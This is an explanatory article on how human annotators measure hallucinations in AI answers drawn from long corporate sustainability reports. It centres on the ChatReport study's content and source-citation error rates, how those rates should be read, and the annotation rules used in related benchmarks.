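# Human-annotated hallucination rates for answers drawn from long reports: content errors and source-citation errors

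## How a model answers from a long report, and what can go wrong

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often give one a document, such as a contract, a clinical guideline or a company's annual environmental report, and ask it questions about the document. The answer can contain a statement that the document does not support but that is hard to notice because it is fluent and plausible. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. To measure how common hallucinations are, they ask people, known as annotators, to compare answers with the document. Many systems also list the parts of the document that an answer is based on, and annotators can check that list too.

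Corporate sustainability reports are a good test case because they are long and expensive for people to read. For *CHATREPORT*, Ni, Bingler and colleagues (2023) collected 9,781 of them and found that the average length had grown from 59 pages for fiscal year 2017 to 70 pages for 2021. They built a question-answering system for such reports, also called ChatReport, and scored the content of its answers separately from the sources. The system is old but simple, and current products still use its main parts.

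### Passages, retrieval and source numbers

A model takes its instructions, the question and any supplied text as a single input, the prompt. Every model has a maximum prompt length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Ni and colleagues trimmed ChatReport prompts that were longer than about 4,000 tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens a page. At that rate, a 70-page report takes up about 28,000 tokens, roughly seven times ChatReport's limit.

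A program first cuts the report into numbered passages (papers often call them "chunks") of 500 characters each. Ni and colleagues chose this length because it worked best for retrieval, the step that finds passages relevant to the question. Neighbouring passages share 20 characters, or three or four words. A second program, called an embedding model, turns each passage and the question into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then picks the 20 passages whose lists are closest to the question's and puts them into the prompt with their passage numbers. If the prompt is still too long, the system drops the least relevant passages. The model therefore has at most 10,000 characters of passages to work from.

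The prompt specifies a reply in two parts: the text of the answer and a list of the source numbers that the answer refers to. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates the text, so nothing guarantees that the list is right.

Splitting a report into passages itself causes errors. In one of ChatReport's prompts, a passage from the insurer Assurant's report broke off mid-sentence after mentioning costs "associated with tracking". Another passage, from later in the report, began with "climate hazards". The model combined these fragments of two unrelated sentences and listed the costs of tracking climate hazards, a plausible risk, among the company's risks. It did this although the prompt warned that passages might begin or end mid-sentence.

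Retrieval has a different weakness. It finds some of the relevant evidence much more often than all of it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured this using questions that each needed two to four separate facts from news articles. With ten passages per question, retrieval found at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. The facts were spread across 609 articles, so these figures don't carry over to a single report. But a single report can also separate related facts, for example by giving an emissions target on page 9 and the exceptions to it on page 61. If retrieval finds only page 9, the model answers without the exceptions. If it finds neither page, the model may reply that the report has no target.

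Current models can often do without retrieval. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a limit of 1 million tokens for every model in the current Claude line-up, or about 2,500 pages at the rate above. Putting everything in the prompt probably helps, at least when the alternative is a handful of passages. Banerjee and colleagues gave five models questions about a pool of eleven research papers, either with all eleven papers in the prompt or with only the three paragraphs that best matched the question. All five scored higher with the full papers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 0.566 with the better of two retrieval set-ups to 0.697. With retrieved paragraphs, the models also declined to answer 24–40% of the questions that did have an answer, compared with 13–18% with the full text. The scores are based on just 38 questions, and three paragraphs is very little text, so the direction of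 the result is more reliable than its size.

Systems still number passages, even though space in a model's input is no longer scarce. Anthropic's citation feature for developers splits a document into sentences and passes them to the model with the question. The reply is a series of text blocks, each of which can hold a claim and its citations. For a PDF, the citations are given as page ranges. Retrieval is also still in use. By default, OpenAI's *file search* cuts files into passages of 800 tokens that overlap by 400. Passages can start or stop mid-sentence, but because of the overlap, any sentence of ordinary length appears whole in at least one of them. The tool searches by both keyword and meaning, then reranks the results.

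### Unsupported is not the same as false

When a model answers from a supplied document, a hallucination is a statement in the answer that the document does not support, even if the statement is true. This differs from the word's use in everyday talk about AI, where it refers to something a model made up, which people mostly assume is false.

A true statement can therefore be a hallucination. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article described how Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, and a model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year was correct, but Maynez and colleagues class it as a hallucination because it was not in the article. They do the same with the journalist's own summary, which also contained the year.

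Conversely, an answer can be false without containing a hallucination if the report itself is wrong. Suppose a company reports yearly emissions of 40,000 tonnes because somebody forgot to include a factory. An answer that repeats this figure is false, but the report fully supports it. Sustainability reports are especially prone to this problem because companies write them about themselves. For this reason, Ni and colleagues list a bias towards the firm's perspective among their system's limitations.

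Maynez and colleagues themselves argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual. This looks risky, because over 90% of the material that models in their study added from outside the article was wrong. Those were summarisers from 2020, and the share is probably much lower for today's models. The better argument for the strict definition, which counts even true additions as hallucinations, is that someone who asks what a report contains wants only that, and an annotator can check the answer against the document without researching the company. However, an answer with no hallucinations can still mislead its reader about the world.

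### Contradicting the document, or going beyond it

An older division, used by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their intrinsic example, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, but the summary gives 2021. In their extrinsic example, the summary states that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the source doesn't mention China. That statement may well be true, but nobody can verify it from the source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a more recent survey, keeps the same two classes and repeats the caution that extrinsic hallucinations often contain accurate information.

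An annotator can prove a contradiction with one passage, but has to search the whole document to show that something is missing from it. Both count as errors in scoring answers from a report.

A rate of "intrinsic hallucinations" means little without knowing which definition was used, because papers define the term differently. Maynez and colleagues, on whose work Ji and colleagues drew, divided hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination distorts material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. One summary called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the article contains all the terms used in the claim but doesn't confirm it. Under Ji and colleagues' wording, a claim that the article neither confirms nor denies would be extrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues,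 2025) uses "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Its "intrinsic" category includes statements that the input merely fails to support, which would seem to include the claim about China.

Researchers also disagree, more deeply, about what an answer should be measured against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every study to state its reference for truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict, which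 seems reasonable. Their own definition, however, counts only claims that are false by the chosen reference. In another of their examples, a model makes up a population of two million for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and they mark the claim as unknown because the reference has no population figure. The definition by lack of support would count it as an error.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose another way to narrow the term, limiting it to errors that a model states with confidence. This would exclude a wrong answer that opens with "I am not sure, but maybe". Of the 91 papers they audited with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

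Studies that use human annotators agree with each other somewhat more than this suggests. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations published between 2019 and 2024. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common test, and only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge. But five papers gave no definition of hallucination, and in 11 it was unclear what the annotators had compared the output with.

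### Is the content supported, and are the sources right?

Take an invented cement company whose sustainability report includes these three passages.

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| 31 | Emissions from our own operations fell by 12% between 2019 and 2022. |
| 58 | A committee of the board reviews climate risks four times a year. |
| 90 | Solar panels power the visitor centre at our head office. |

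A user asks how the board oversees climate risk and what the company is doing about its emissions. The model answers: "A board committee reviews climate risks four times a year. The company cut emissions from its own operations by 12% between 2019 and 2022 and aims to reach net zero by 2040." It cites passages 58 and 90.

Suppose the report contains no net-zero target. The last part of the answer is then a content error, because the document does not support it. It would still be a content error if the company had announced a 2040 target in a press release. The answer also has a source error, which means that its list of sources names the wrong passages or omits ones that support the answer. Here the list includes passage 90, which is about the visitor centre and supports nothing in the answer, and omits passage 31, the source of the correct 12% figure.

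Either fault can occur alone. If the model had left out the net-zero target, the report would have supported its whole answer, but a reader who looked up passage 90 to check the emissions figure would still have found solar panels. Citing passage 31 instead of passage 90 would correct the citations for the first two claims but leave the invented target in place. The content and citation checks are not fully independent, though, because no passage supports the target and so no citation for it could be correct. Anyone who scores citations therefore has to decide how to treat answers with content errors.

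Models still make source errors when the whole text is in the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues hid two relevant sentences in book text of up to a million characters, then asked models to answer a question and give the number of every line the answer was based on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence in 64.6% of cases and the supporting one in only 21.4%. GPT-5 cited them in 95.1% and 98.6% of cases, so long prompts don't cause this problem in every model. The supporting sentence agreed with common knowledge, and a model may not cite a line for a fact it already has.

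Studies usually summarize such checks with the hallucination-free rate, which is the share of answers in which annotators found no error of the kind being scored. A set of answers can therefore have one rate for content and another for sources. The answer about the cement company lowers both rates.

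## The ChatReport study of 110 answers

Ni and colleagues ran ChatReport with two OpenAI models and checked every answer by hand, once for its content and once for its sources. The first model, which they call ChatGPT, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and its results date from June 28, 2023. The results for GPT-4, a larger and generally more capable model, date from July 6. Both models are long out of date, so their rates are of historical interest, but the scoring still deserves a close look because the published figures are easy to misread.

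### The prompt

For each question, ChatReport gave the model about 20 passages of 500 characters. Ni and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the likeliest next word every time, so repeated runs give much the same answer. The prompt told the model to respond as a senior equity analyst with expertise in climate science. It split the reply into two parts, labelled ANSWER and SOURCES. An answer of several sentences therefore came with a single list of passage numbers, and an annotator had to work out which passage went with which sentence.

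Ni and colleagues also put rules in the prompt. The first two told the model to ground its answer in specific extracts and to admit uncertainty instead of making something up. Climate experts on the team then commented on sample answers, and ChatGPT rewrote their comments as general rules. The team kept five of these for all questions and added one for each question. Most of the five tell the model to be suspicious, for example by watching for greenwashing and being critical of "cheap talk", meaning statements that cost a company nothing to make.

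These rules affected what the annotators had to check. Ni and colleagues print a full set of answers about the 2022 report of the bank UBS, which was not part of the test. Seven of the eleven answers state that something is missing or unclear, for instance that the report "lacks concrete data". Many of these are absence claims, statements that the document does not contain something. A model given only 20 passages has no access to the rest of the report, and it has no passage number to cite for something that is missing. The published definitions of the two errors don't mention absence claims.

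Ni and colleagues print one pair of answers, written with and without the rules on critical thinking, but did not measure how much difference the rules made. Jansen, in *Corporate Sustainability Analysis via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later tested ChatReport's prompt against a plainer one, using a newer GPT-3.5 model and 96 yes-or-no claims about 12 companies. In one test, the model saw only irrelevant passages from the right company's documents, so it had no grounds for a "yes". It wrongly replied "yes" 63 times with the plain prompt and 32 times with ChatReport's. When the model saw all the relevant passages, ChatReport's prompt reduced the number of false claims it accepted from 28 to 17, but raised the number of true claims it rejected from 2 to 8. The plain prompt did better when the passages came from a document unrelated to any company, but that test had only eight items. The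 suspicious tone of ChatReport's prompt probably prevented some unsupported statements in 2023 but also caused some unwarranted doubt.

### Ten reports, eleven questions

The test questions are based on the eleven recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which the Financial Stability Board, an international body, set up in 2015. The recommendations cover what companies should disclose and are grouped under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Experts on the ChatReport team turned each recommendation into a question. The first is how the company's board oversees climate-related risks and opportunities. Some of the others have several parts, which creates more opportunities for error in the answer. The tenth is whether the company discloses its greenhouse gas emissions in three standard categories, what the related risks are, and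 whether they differ between categories.

Ni and colleagues drew ten reports at random and asked all eleven questions about each, which gave 110 answers per model. The companies were all listed on the New York Stock Exchange and included Walmart, JPMorgan Chase and Assurant. Seven of the reports were from 2021 or 2022. Two were from 2016, before the task force published its recommendations, and probably contained little information relevant to some of the questions. Outside the test, when Ni and colleagues asked the first question about JPMorgan's 2015 report, the answer was that the report gave no specific information. If the two 2016 reports produced many such answers, the scores depend partly on how the annotators treated claims that a report lacked information.

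Two annotators marked each answer as pass or fail on content and, separately, on sources, and a third decided when they disagreed. All the annotators were co-authors of the paper, including climate researchers and specialists in language processing, so they knew the subject far better than most hired annotators would have. But they were also scoring their own system, and Ni and colleagues don't mention hiding which model had written each answer. This might have made the annotators lenient overall, though it gave them no obvious reason to favour one model over the other.

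### The two definitions

An answer passes on content only if the report supports every detail in it. It fails if the model has extrapolated from what the report contains.

An answer passes on sources only if its content has passed and the model "honestly reports its references", so any answer with a content error also counts as having a source error. With this rule, annotators don't have to decide which passage a model should cite for a claim that no passage supports.

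Both definitions are less precise than they look. The content definition compares the answer with the report, but Ni and colleagues describe the resulting dataset's labels as showing whether the references fully support the answer. If an answer contains a correct figure from a page that retrieval never found, it passes when the annotator checks the whole report but fails when the annotator checks only the retrieved passages. Such cases may be rare, since a model is unlikely to produce the right figure without seeing it, but a general statement about a company's policies could easily be correct without support from the passages.

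An appendix also describes the source rate as the share of answers that include all supportive sources. Under that wording, an answer fails if it leaves out a passage that supports it. It's less clear whether an answer fails if it lists every supporting passage plus an irrelevant one. The phrase "honestly reports its references" suggests that it should, because the answer would cite a source that the model had not used.

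### What the source rate counts

Ni and colleagues print two rates for each model. The other figures in this table are a reconstruction.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Content rate, as published | 83.63% | 69.09% |
| Source rate, as published | 75.00% | 72.37% |
| Answers with no content error (reconstructed) | 92 of 110 | 76 of 110 |
| Correct sources among those answers (reconstructed) | 69 of 92 | 55 of 76 |
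| Answers with neither error (reconstructed) | 69 of 110, or 62.7% | 55 of 110, or 50.0% |

According to the caption to the published results, the source rate is a conditional rate, the share of answers with correct sources among those with no content error. This explains how GPT-4's source rate can be about three points higher than its content rate, the share of answers with no content error. If both rates covered all 110 answers, the source rate couldn't be higher, because every content error also counts as a source error.

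This fits the arithmetic, since 75% of 110 answers would be 82.5 answers, which is impossible, while 75% of 92 is exactly 69. For content, only 92 out of 110 comes close to ChatGPT's published rate. The exact value is 83.636%, so Ni and colleagues seem to have truncated it instead of rounding up to 83.64%. Likewise, only 76 out of 110 fits GPT-4's content rate, and only 55 out of 76 fits its source rate. These counts are inferred from the percentages alone. The direct way to confirm them would be to count the labels in the annotated data, which Ni and colleagues have released with their code.

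Multiplying the two published rates gives the joint rate, the share of all answers with neither a content error nor a source error. It is 62.7% for ChatGPT (92/110 × 69/92 = 69/110) and 50% for GPT-4 (55/110). The joint rate matters to someone who wants to rely on an answer and also look up its source, and it is a good deal lower than either published rate.

ChatGPT gave 18 answers with content errors and another 23 with only source errors. GPT-4 gave 34 answers with content errors and another 21 with only source errors.

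A conditional rate is a poor way to compare two models because it covers different answers for each. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had similar conditional rates for listing the right sources (75.00% and 72.37%), but GPT-4's rate leaves out the 34 answers in which it made a content error, and those may have had the most complicated evidence. In an extreme case, a model that got the content right in 11 of 110 answers and listed the right sources for all 11 would have a conditional source rate of 100% and a joint rate of 10%.

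The published rates also don't show which model listed its sources better overall. Finding out would require separately judging the source lists in answers with content errors, based on the claims that did have support. If all those lists were good, the share of answers with good lists would be 87 of 110 for ChatGPT (79.1%) and 89 of 110 for GPT-4 (80.9%). If they were all bad, the shares would be 62.7% and 50.0%. ChatGPT's range lies entirely inside GPT-4's, so either model could have done better.

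Jansen misleadingly summarises the ChatGPT results as a "hallucination-free rate of 83% and an accuracy of 75%". The 75% covers only the source lists of answers that had already passed on content, but readers will probably take "accuracy" to mean that three out of four answers were right.

Ni and colleagues lead with the 83.63%, which they call satisfactory, partly because an earlier study of search engines found a much lower rate on a different task. The 62.7% seems at least as important for a tool whose main safeguard is that users can check its sources. Both figures have wide margins of error because all the answers come from only ten reports.

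### An invented risk and the wrong committee

Ni and colleagues describe two content errors in detail. One is the invented risk in the answer about Assurant, where the model joined a passage ending in costs "associated with tracking" to one beginning with "climate hazards". The passages, numbered 174 and 186, were nearly 6,000 characters apart in the report, or roughly two pages, since each passage adds about 480 new characters. Retrieval had left out everything in between, so the model could read the second fragment as the end of the first sentence.

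This error is hard to catch. Ni and colleagues argue that users can easily check ChatReport's answers by searching for keywords, because the answers stay close to the report's wording. This works well for another answer about Assurant, which said that the company had analysed the climate risks at ten of its facilities. A search for those words leads to a passage that confirms it. But a user checking the mistaken answer would also find "tracking" and "climate hazards" in the report. Even a correct list of the passages the model used, 174 and 186, would look fine at a glance. To see the mistake, the user has to read past the end of passage 174 and find out what Assurant was tracking.

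GPT-4 made the other error when answering the question about Walmart's board. Walmart's executive leadership team reviews the company's climate strategy at least once a year. The board's Nominating and Governance Committee receives updates from the chief sustainability officer, and it discussed the strategy in 2021. ChatGPT reported these facts separately, but GPT-4 attributed the leadership team's annual review to the committee. It wrote that the board oversees climate risk through the committee, "which reviews the climate strategy at least annually".

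GPT-4 credited the directors with a yearly review that the managers carry out. This error changes the answer, because an investor who asks how the board oversees climate risk wants to know what the directors do, not what the managers they supervise do. Searching the report for "at least annually" does help catch it, because the sentence with that phrase names the leadership team.

The rest of GPT-4's answer about Walmart covers how the board engages with stakeholders and which other groups have responsibilities. Ni and colleagues don't object to any of this, but under their rules the one wrong clause makes the whole answer a content error. By the written definition, it is then also a source error. However, the published source rate excludes the answer, so the answer lowers only the content rate.

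### Why GPT-4 scored lower

Ni and colleagues were surprised that ChatGPT beat GPT-4, the more capable model, by 16 answers on content. They attribute this to GPT-4 summarising at a higher level and drawing unnecessary inferences, which produced errors of detail. Even a minor error fails an answer, so many of GPT-4's answers failed. They chose ChatGPT for the system partly for this reason and partly because GPT-4's errors were harder to spot. The annotators agreed with each other much less often about GPT-4's answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.21, against 0.54 for ChatGPT's.

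One of the paper's own measurements seems to conflict with the idea that GPT-4 summarises more freely than ChatGPT. A model that summarises more freely would normally share fewer words with its source, but GPT-4 shared more. The paper measured this with ROUGE precision, the share of an answer's wording that also appears in the retrieved passages. For single words, it was 85.20% for GPT-4 and 69.89% for ChatGPT. For pairs of neighbouring words, it was 50.31% and 35.12%.

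The two findings are compatible because ROUGE ignores who did what. In GPT-4's answer about Walmart, the committee and the yearly review are both real, and only the link between them is wrong. The invented risk at Assurant also uses the report's own words. High overlap shows that a model has drawn on the passages, but not that it has combined their details correctly.

The explanation is plausible but poorly supported. Ni and colleagues base it on a comparison of the two Walmart answers, and don't say how many of GPT-4's 34 content errors were faulty inferences. They also don't discuss whether the prompt contributed. They had developed it using ChatGPT, with rules to correct that model's habits, such as flattering the user and writing too much, so it may have suited GPT-4 less well. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT did better in this system, but gives little evidence of which model was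 generally more faithful to a document.

### Later use of the scheme and the data

*Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering* (Schimanski, Ni and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, kept the division into content and sources in a changed form. It scored "source quality" and "answer attributability". An answer has good source quality if it cites no irrelevant passage, and cites at least one passage whenever relevant ones are available. Unlike ChatReport's appendix, this doesn't require the answer to cite all the supporting passages. Attributability is the share of an answer's sentences that the cited passage supports. A sentence with a missing or badly formatted citation counts as a failure, so the score mixes content with citation. Neither score measures whether some other part of the document supports the sentence.

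For one of their test sets, they used ChatReport's code to find the ten most relevant passages for each of 110 prompts, based on the same eleven climate questions. Nobody had labelled which of these passages were relevant, so they could not score source quality. To score attributability, they used two programs to judge each sentence and counted it only if both classified it as supported. GPT-4 scored 61.22 and GPT-3.5 scored 46.73, the reverse of their order in 2023.

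This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the scoring rules and the prompt had both changed. One wrong clause in a four-sentence answer now lowers the attributability score by a quarter, whereas in 2023 it made the whole answer count as wrong. The new prompt also required a reference in a strict format at the end of every sentence. A model that followed the format more reliably would gain points even if its content was no better. Both changes could have helped GPT-4. The ranking of the two models evidently depended on the prompt and the scoring rules, which is a good reason not to treat the 2023 order as a fact about the models.

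*DIRAS* (Ni, Schimanski and colleagues, 2024) addressed the lack of relevance labels. It collected questions that real users had put to ChatReport and labelled passages from company reports as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to each one. Two annotators again worked independently, and a specialist in corporate climate disclosure settled conflicts. Researchers can use such labels to find relevant evidence that retrieval missed, which they can't do by checking only the cited passages. But the labels apply to passages rather than answers, and they don't test whether the 2023 content and source labels were right. Jansen didn't retest those 2023 labels either, calling the published rates hard to verify because an expert would have to evaluate the answers by hand.

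## Deciding whether the report supports the content

To check an answer's content by hand, an annotator must identify the answer's claims, find the evidence for them, and decide whether that evidence is good enough. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used procedure for this, called Attributable to Identified Sources. Its central test is whether a reader would accept the model's statement with "According to this document" added in front of it.

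### Understanding the statement before seeing the source

What a statement means often depends on the conversation around it. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". Annotators test the full claim, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The claim passes because his age follows from those dates, even though the source doesn't state it.

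The procedure has two stages. In the first, annotators see the question and the answer but not the source, and decide whether they understand everything in the answer. An answer that contains an unclear "he" or "the project" fails and doesn't go on to the second stage. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial. An annotator who can see the source may use it to work out what an unclear answer means without noticing. If an answer about Walmart said only that "the committee" reviews the climate strategy, an annotator with the report open would know which committee was meant, but the user might guess wrong.

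In the second stage, annotators see the source and decide whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. They must reject an answer that is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. They must ignore whether the source is correct and whether the answer is relevant to the question. In one worked example, an answer says the New York subway opened in "late 1904". It fails because the source gives only the year, even though the subway did open that October.

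Rashkin and colleagues tested the procedure on conversational answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. They trained nine full-time annotators, had five of them judge each item, and took the majority verdict. Depending on the dataset, pairs of annotators agreed 88–92% of the time on whether the source supported the output. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for one of the two sets of conversational answers.

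These agreement figures are good partly because the annotators were lenient in the same way. Two of the researchers also judged 50 news summaries and 50 conversational answers, and the annotators agreed with them less (alphas of 0.61 and 0.54) than with each other, with the researchers tending to be stricter. Many of the disagreements over conversational answers were about names. For example, the source for an answer about John Mayer mostly used just his surname. The annotators accepted that this was the same person, but the researchers did not.

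### How much inference to allow

Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to apply the test strictly, but their formal definition does not specify the required level of confidence. They let each user of the framework decide how far an answer may depart from the source's wording. Other researchers have set very different limits.

ChatReport's rule is near the strict end, since any extrapolation or partial support counts as a content error. *Averaging Bias* (2026) similarly instructs an automatic judge to require that the source directly support or "trivially" entail every factual claim, and to reject doubtful cases. A prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) is more lenient, requiring only that the document "strongly" imply the statement. The rule for human annotators in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) was looser still, since a passage counted as supporting a claim even if it contained only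 some of the evidence for it.

Passage 58 of the invented cement company's report reads, "A committee of the board reviews climate risks four times a year." Suppose a model answers, "A board committee reviews climate risks every quarter." The passage strongly implies this, because four reviews a year usually means one per quarter, so the answer passes the lenient rule in *FaithLens*. It fails ChatReport's rule because "every quarter" adds a detail about timing, as "late" did in the subway example. The committee could hold all four reviews in the months before the annual report comes out. If the model had added that the committee publishes its findings, the answer would fail both rules. It could still pass the rule in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, because the passage supports part of it.

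The choice of rule can therefore change a comparison between models. Ni and colleagues attributed GPT-4's low content score to unnecessary inferences. Under a more lenient rule, some of its 34 failed answers would probably have passed, and the 16-answer gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT might have been smaller.

For a tool that reports what companies have disclosed, a strict rule seems the better default, since a small change of wording can turn a plan into a commitment. But a strict rule can also label acceptable paraphrases and modest inferences as hallucinations. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which examines why automatic detectors miss hallucinations, includes a category for cases where the human label is questionable, and some of the supposed hallucinations in it are of this kind.

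A strict rule also makes it hard to judge simple arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. An answer that adds up emissions from several factories likewise assumes that the company measured them all the same way.

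Some researchers use a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026), annotators gave 5 points to text in which every claim had explicit support and 4 to text with only "very minor inferences". The answer about quarterly reviews would probably get a 4. A scale records more information, but researchers still have to decide whether a 4 counts as an error before they can calculate a hallucination-free rate.

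### Cases between supported and unsupported

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave borderline cases labels of their own. They collected summaries of short passages by ten models and kept mostly those on which automatic detectors disagreed. Annotators marked every suspicious stretch of text and gave it one of three labels:

- **Questionable:** it is not clearly a hallucination, and people may reasonably disagree.
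- **Benign:** it is clearly a hallucination, but common sense, reasoning or general knowledge supports it, so a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome.
- **Unwanted:** it is clearly a hallucination and not benign. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true.

A summary with no marked text is consistent. Otherwise it takes the worst label that it contains, with benign as the mildest and unwanted as the most serious. The share of summaries that count as hallucinated then depends on which labels one includes. These are the rates for three of the models, all now several generations old:

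| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

The rates are high because Bao and colleagues selected difficult cases, so they are a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in ordinary summaries. The ranking of the models also depends on which labels count as hallucinations. GPT-4o does best if only unwanted hallucinations count, but GPT-3.5-Turbo does best if all three labels count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to joint seventh under the broader definition, because about a fifth of its summaries contained benign hallucinations and nothing worse. For someone who wants to know only what a document contains, the last column is closest to the right measure, since the document doesn't support benign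 additions either. It may be slightly too strict, because some of the questionable cases are probably not hallucinations.

The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" are too vague, and they relabelled some of the same material. One passage described the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. All of Bao and colleagues' annotators had marked this as consistent, although working out the year requires outside knowledge.

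Ding and colleagues replaced these labels with definitions based on logic. A sentence is supported if the document alone implies it. The support is explicit if the document contains an equivalent for every event, relation and state in the sentence, and implicit otherwise. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it follows only from the document combined with outside knowledge. In their main example, an article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Confirming this requires knowing that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Annotators who used this label had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact, rather than rely on a feeling that the statement was probably true.

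Of 2,044 sentences from summaries by various models, 61% had explicit support and 13% had implicit support. About 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document, and 9% depended on outside knowledge (labeled "Out-Dependent"). The error rate per sentence is therefore about 15% if outside knowledge is allowed and about 24% if it isn't.

It is still hard to separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of the world, especially in technical documents. Suppose a report states that "Scope 1 emissions" fell by 12%, and an answer says that emissions from the company's own operations fell by 12%. A climate specialist would consider this a paraphrase, because Scope 1 is the standard term for emissions from sources that a company owns or controls. An annotator who doesn't know the term would have to look it up, and might call the answer unsupported. Guidelines for annotating such reports should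 therefore list the technical terms that annotators may treat as ordinary vocabulary.

### Which text counts as evidence

Annotators also need to know which text to check a statement against. Under Rashkin and colleagues' framework, a statement has to follow from the sources the system identified. If a model makes a correct statement but cites the wrong page, the statement fails, even if another page supports it. The framework therefore combines what ChatReport scored separately as content and sources. To score content alone, annotators have to look beyond the cited passages, at all the retrieved passages or the whole document.

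Checking only the retrieved passages is much quicker. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) did this for questions that came with a set of web documents. Its annotators marked a claim as supported if at least one passage supported it, and as neutral if none supported or contradicted it. This shows whether the model kept to the material in its prompt, but not whether the claim is true of any longer document the passages came from.

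For *PublicHearingBR* (2024), a consultant from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies checked 4,238 model-written statements of the opinions expressed in public hearings. The consultant saw only the four transcript passages most similar to each statement, and could not infer 504 of the statements (11.89%) from them. *PublicHearingBR* calls this an upper bound on the hallucination rate, because the rest of the transcript may support some of these statements.

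Checking an answer against only some of the report's passages can also hide errors. If retrieval finds an emissions target but not the exceptions to it, an annotator who sees only the target will accept an answer that leaves the exceptions out. Likewise, an annotator who saw only the two fragments behind ChatReport's invented risk at Assurant could read them as one sentence, as the model did.

Searching a whole report takes time. By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' study, trained annotators needed an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary, mainly because the news articles were longer. A 70-page report is many times longer than a news article. One compromise, used in the instructions for *LongEval* (2023), is to show annotators the passages most likely to contain the evidence and require them to search further if those aren't enough to decide.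 This works well when the report contains evidence about the statement, because annotators can stop as soon as they find it.

### Claims that something is missing

An absence claim, such as "the report gives no emissions target", usually has no passage to support it, because reports rarely list what they leave out. Applied literally, the "according to this document" test would reject almost every such claim. The exception is a gap that the report itself mentions. For example, one of ChatReport's answers about UBS states that the bank cannot assess climate risks for some portfolios because it lacks the data. If the bank's report says so, an annotator can find the passage and check the claim like any other. A statement that the report itself lacks data is different, because it is the model's own judgment of the report.

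ChatReport's prompt encouraged such verdicts. One of its rules instructed the model to examine whether a report was grounded in "quantifiable, concrete data or vague, unverifiable statements" and to communicate its findings. To show the effect of the rules on critical thinking, Ni and colleagues print two answers about Toyota's climate risks, one written with the rules and one without. Only the answer written with them adds that the report "lacks concrete data" on the financial impact. The same phrase appears in four of the eleven answers about UBS, and two of those four also state that the report "relies on vague statements". The model was repeating wording from its instructions, so it is doubtful that each of these sentences reflects a separate finding about the report.

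Ni and colleagues use an answer about Assurant's ten facilities to show how easily readers can trace an answer. It contains another such claim. Keyword searches find evidence for the first two of its three sentences. According to the third, the report "lacks concrete data" on how well the company's strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios. Ni and colleagues give no evidence for this sentence and don't comment on it. A keyword search couldn't confirm it, because the report might discuss resilience in different words.

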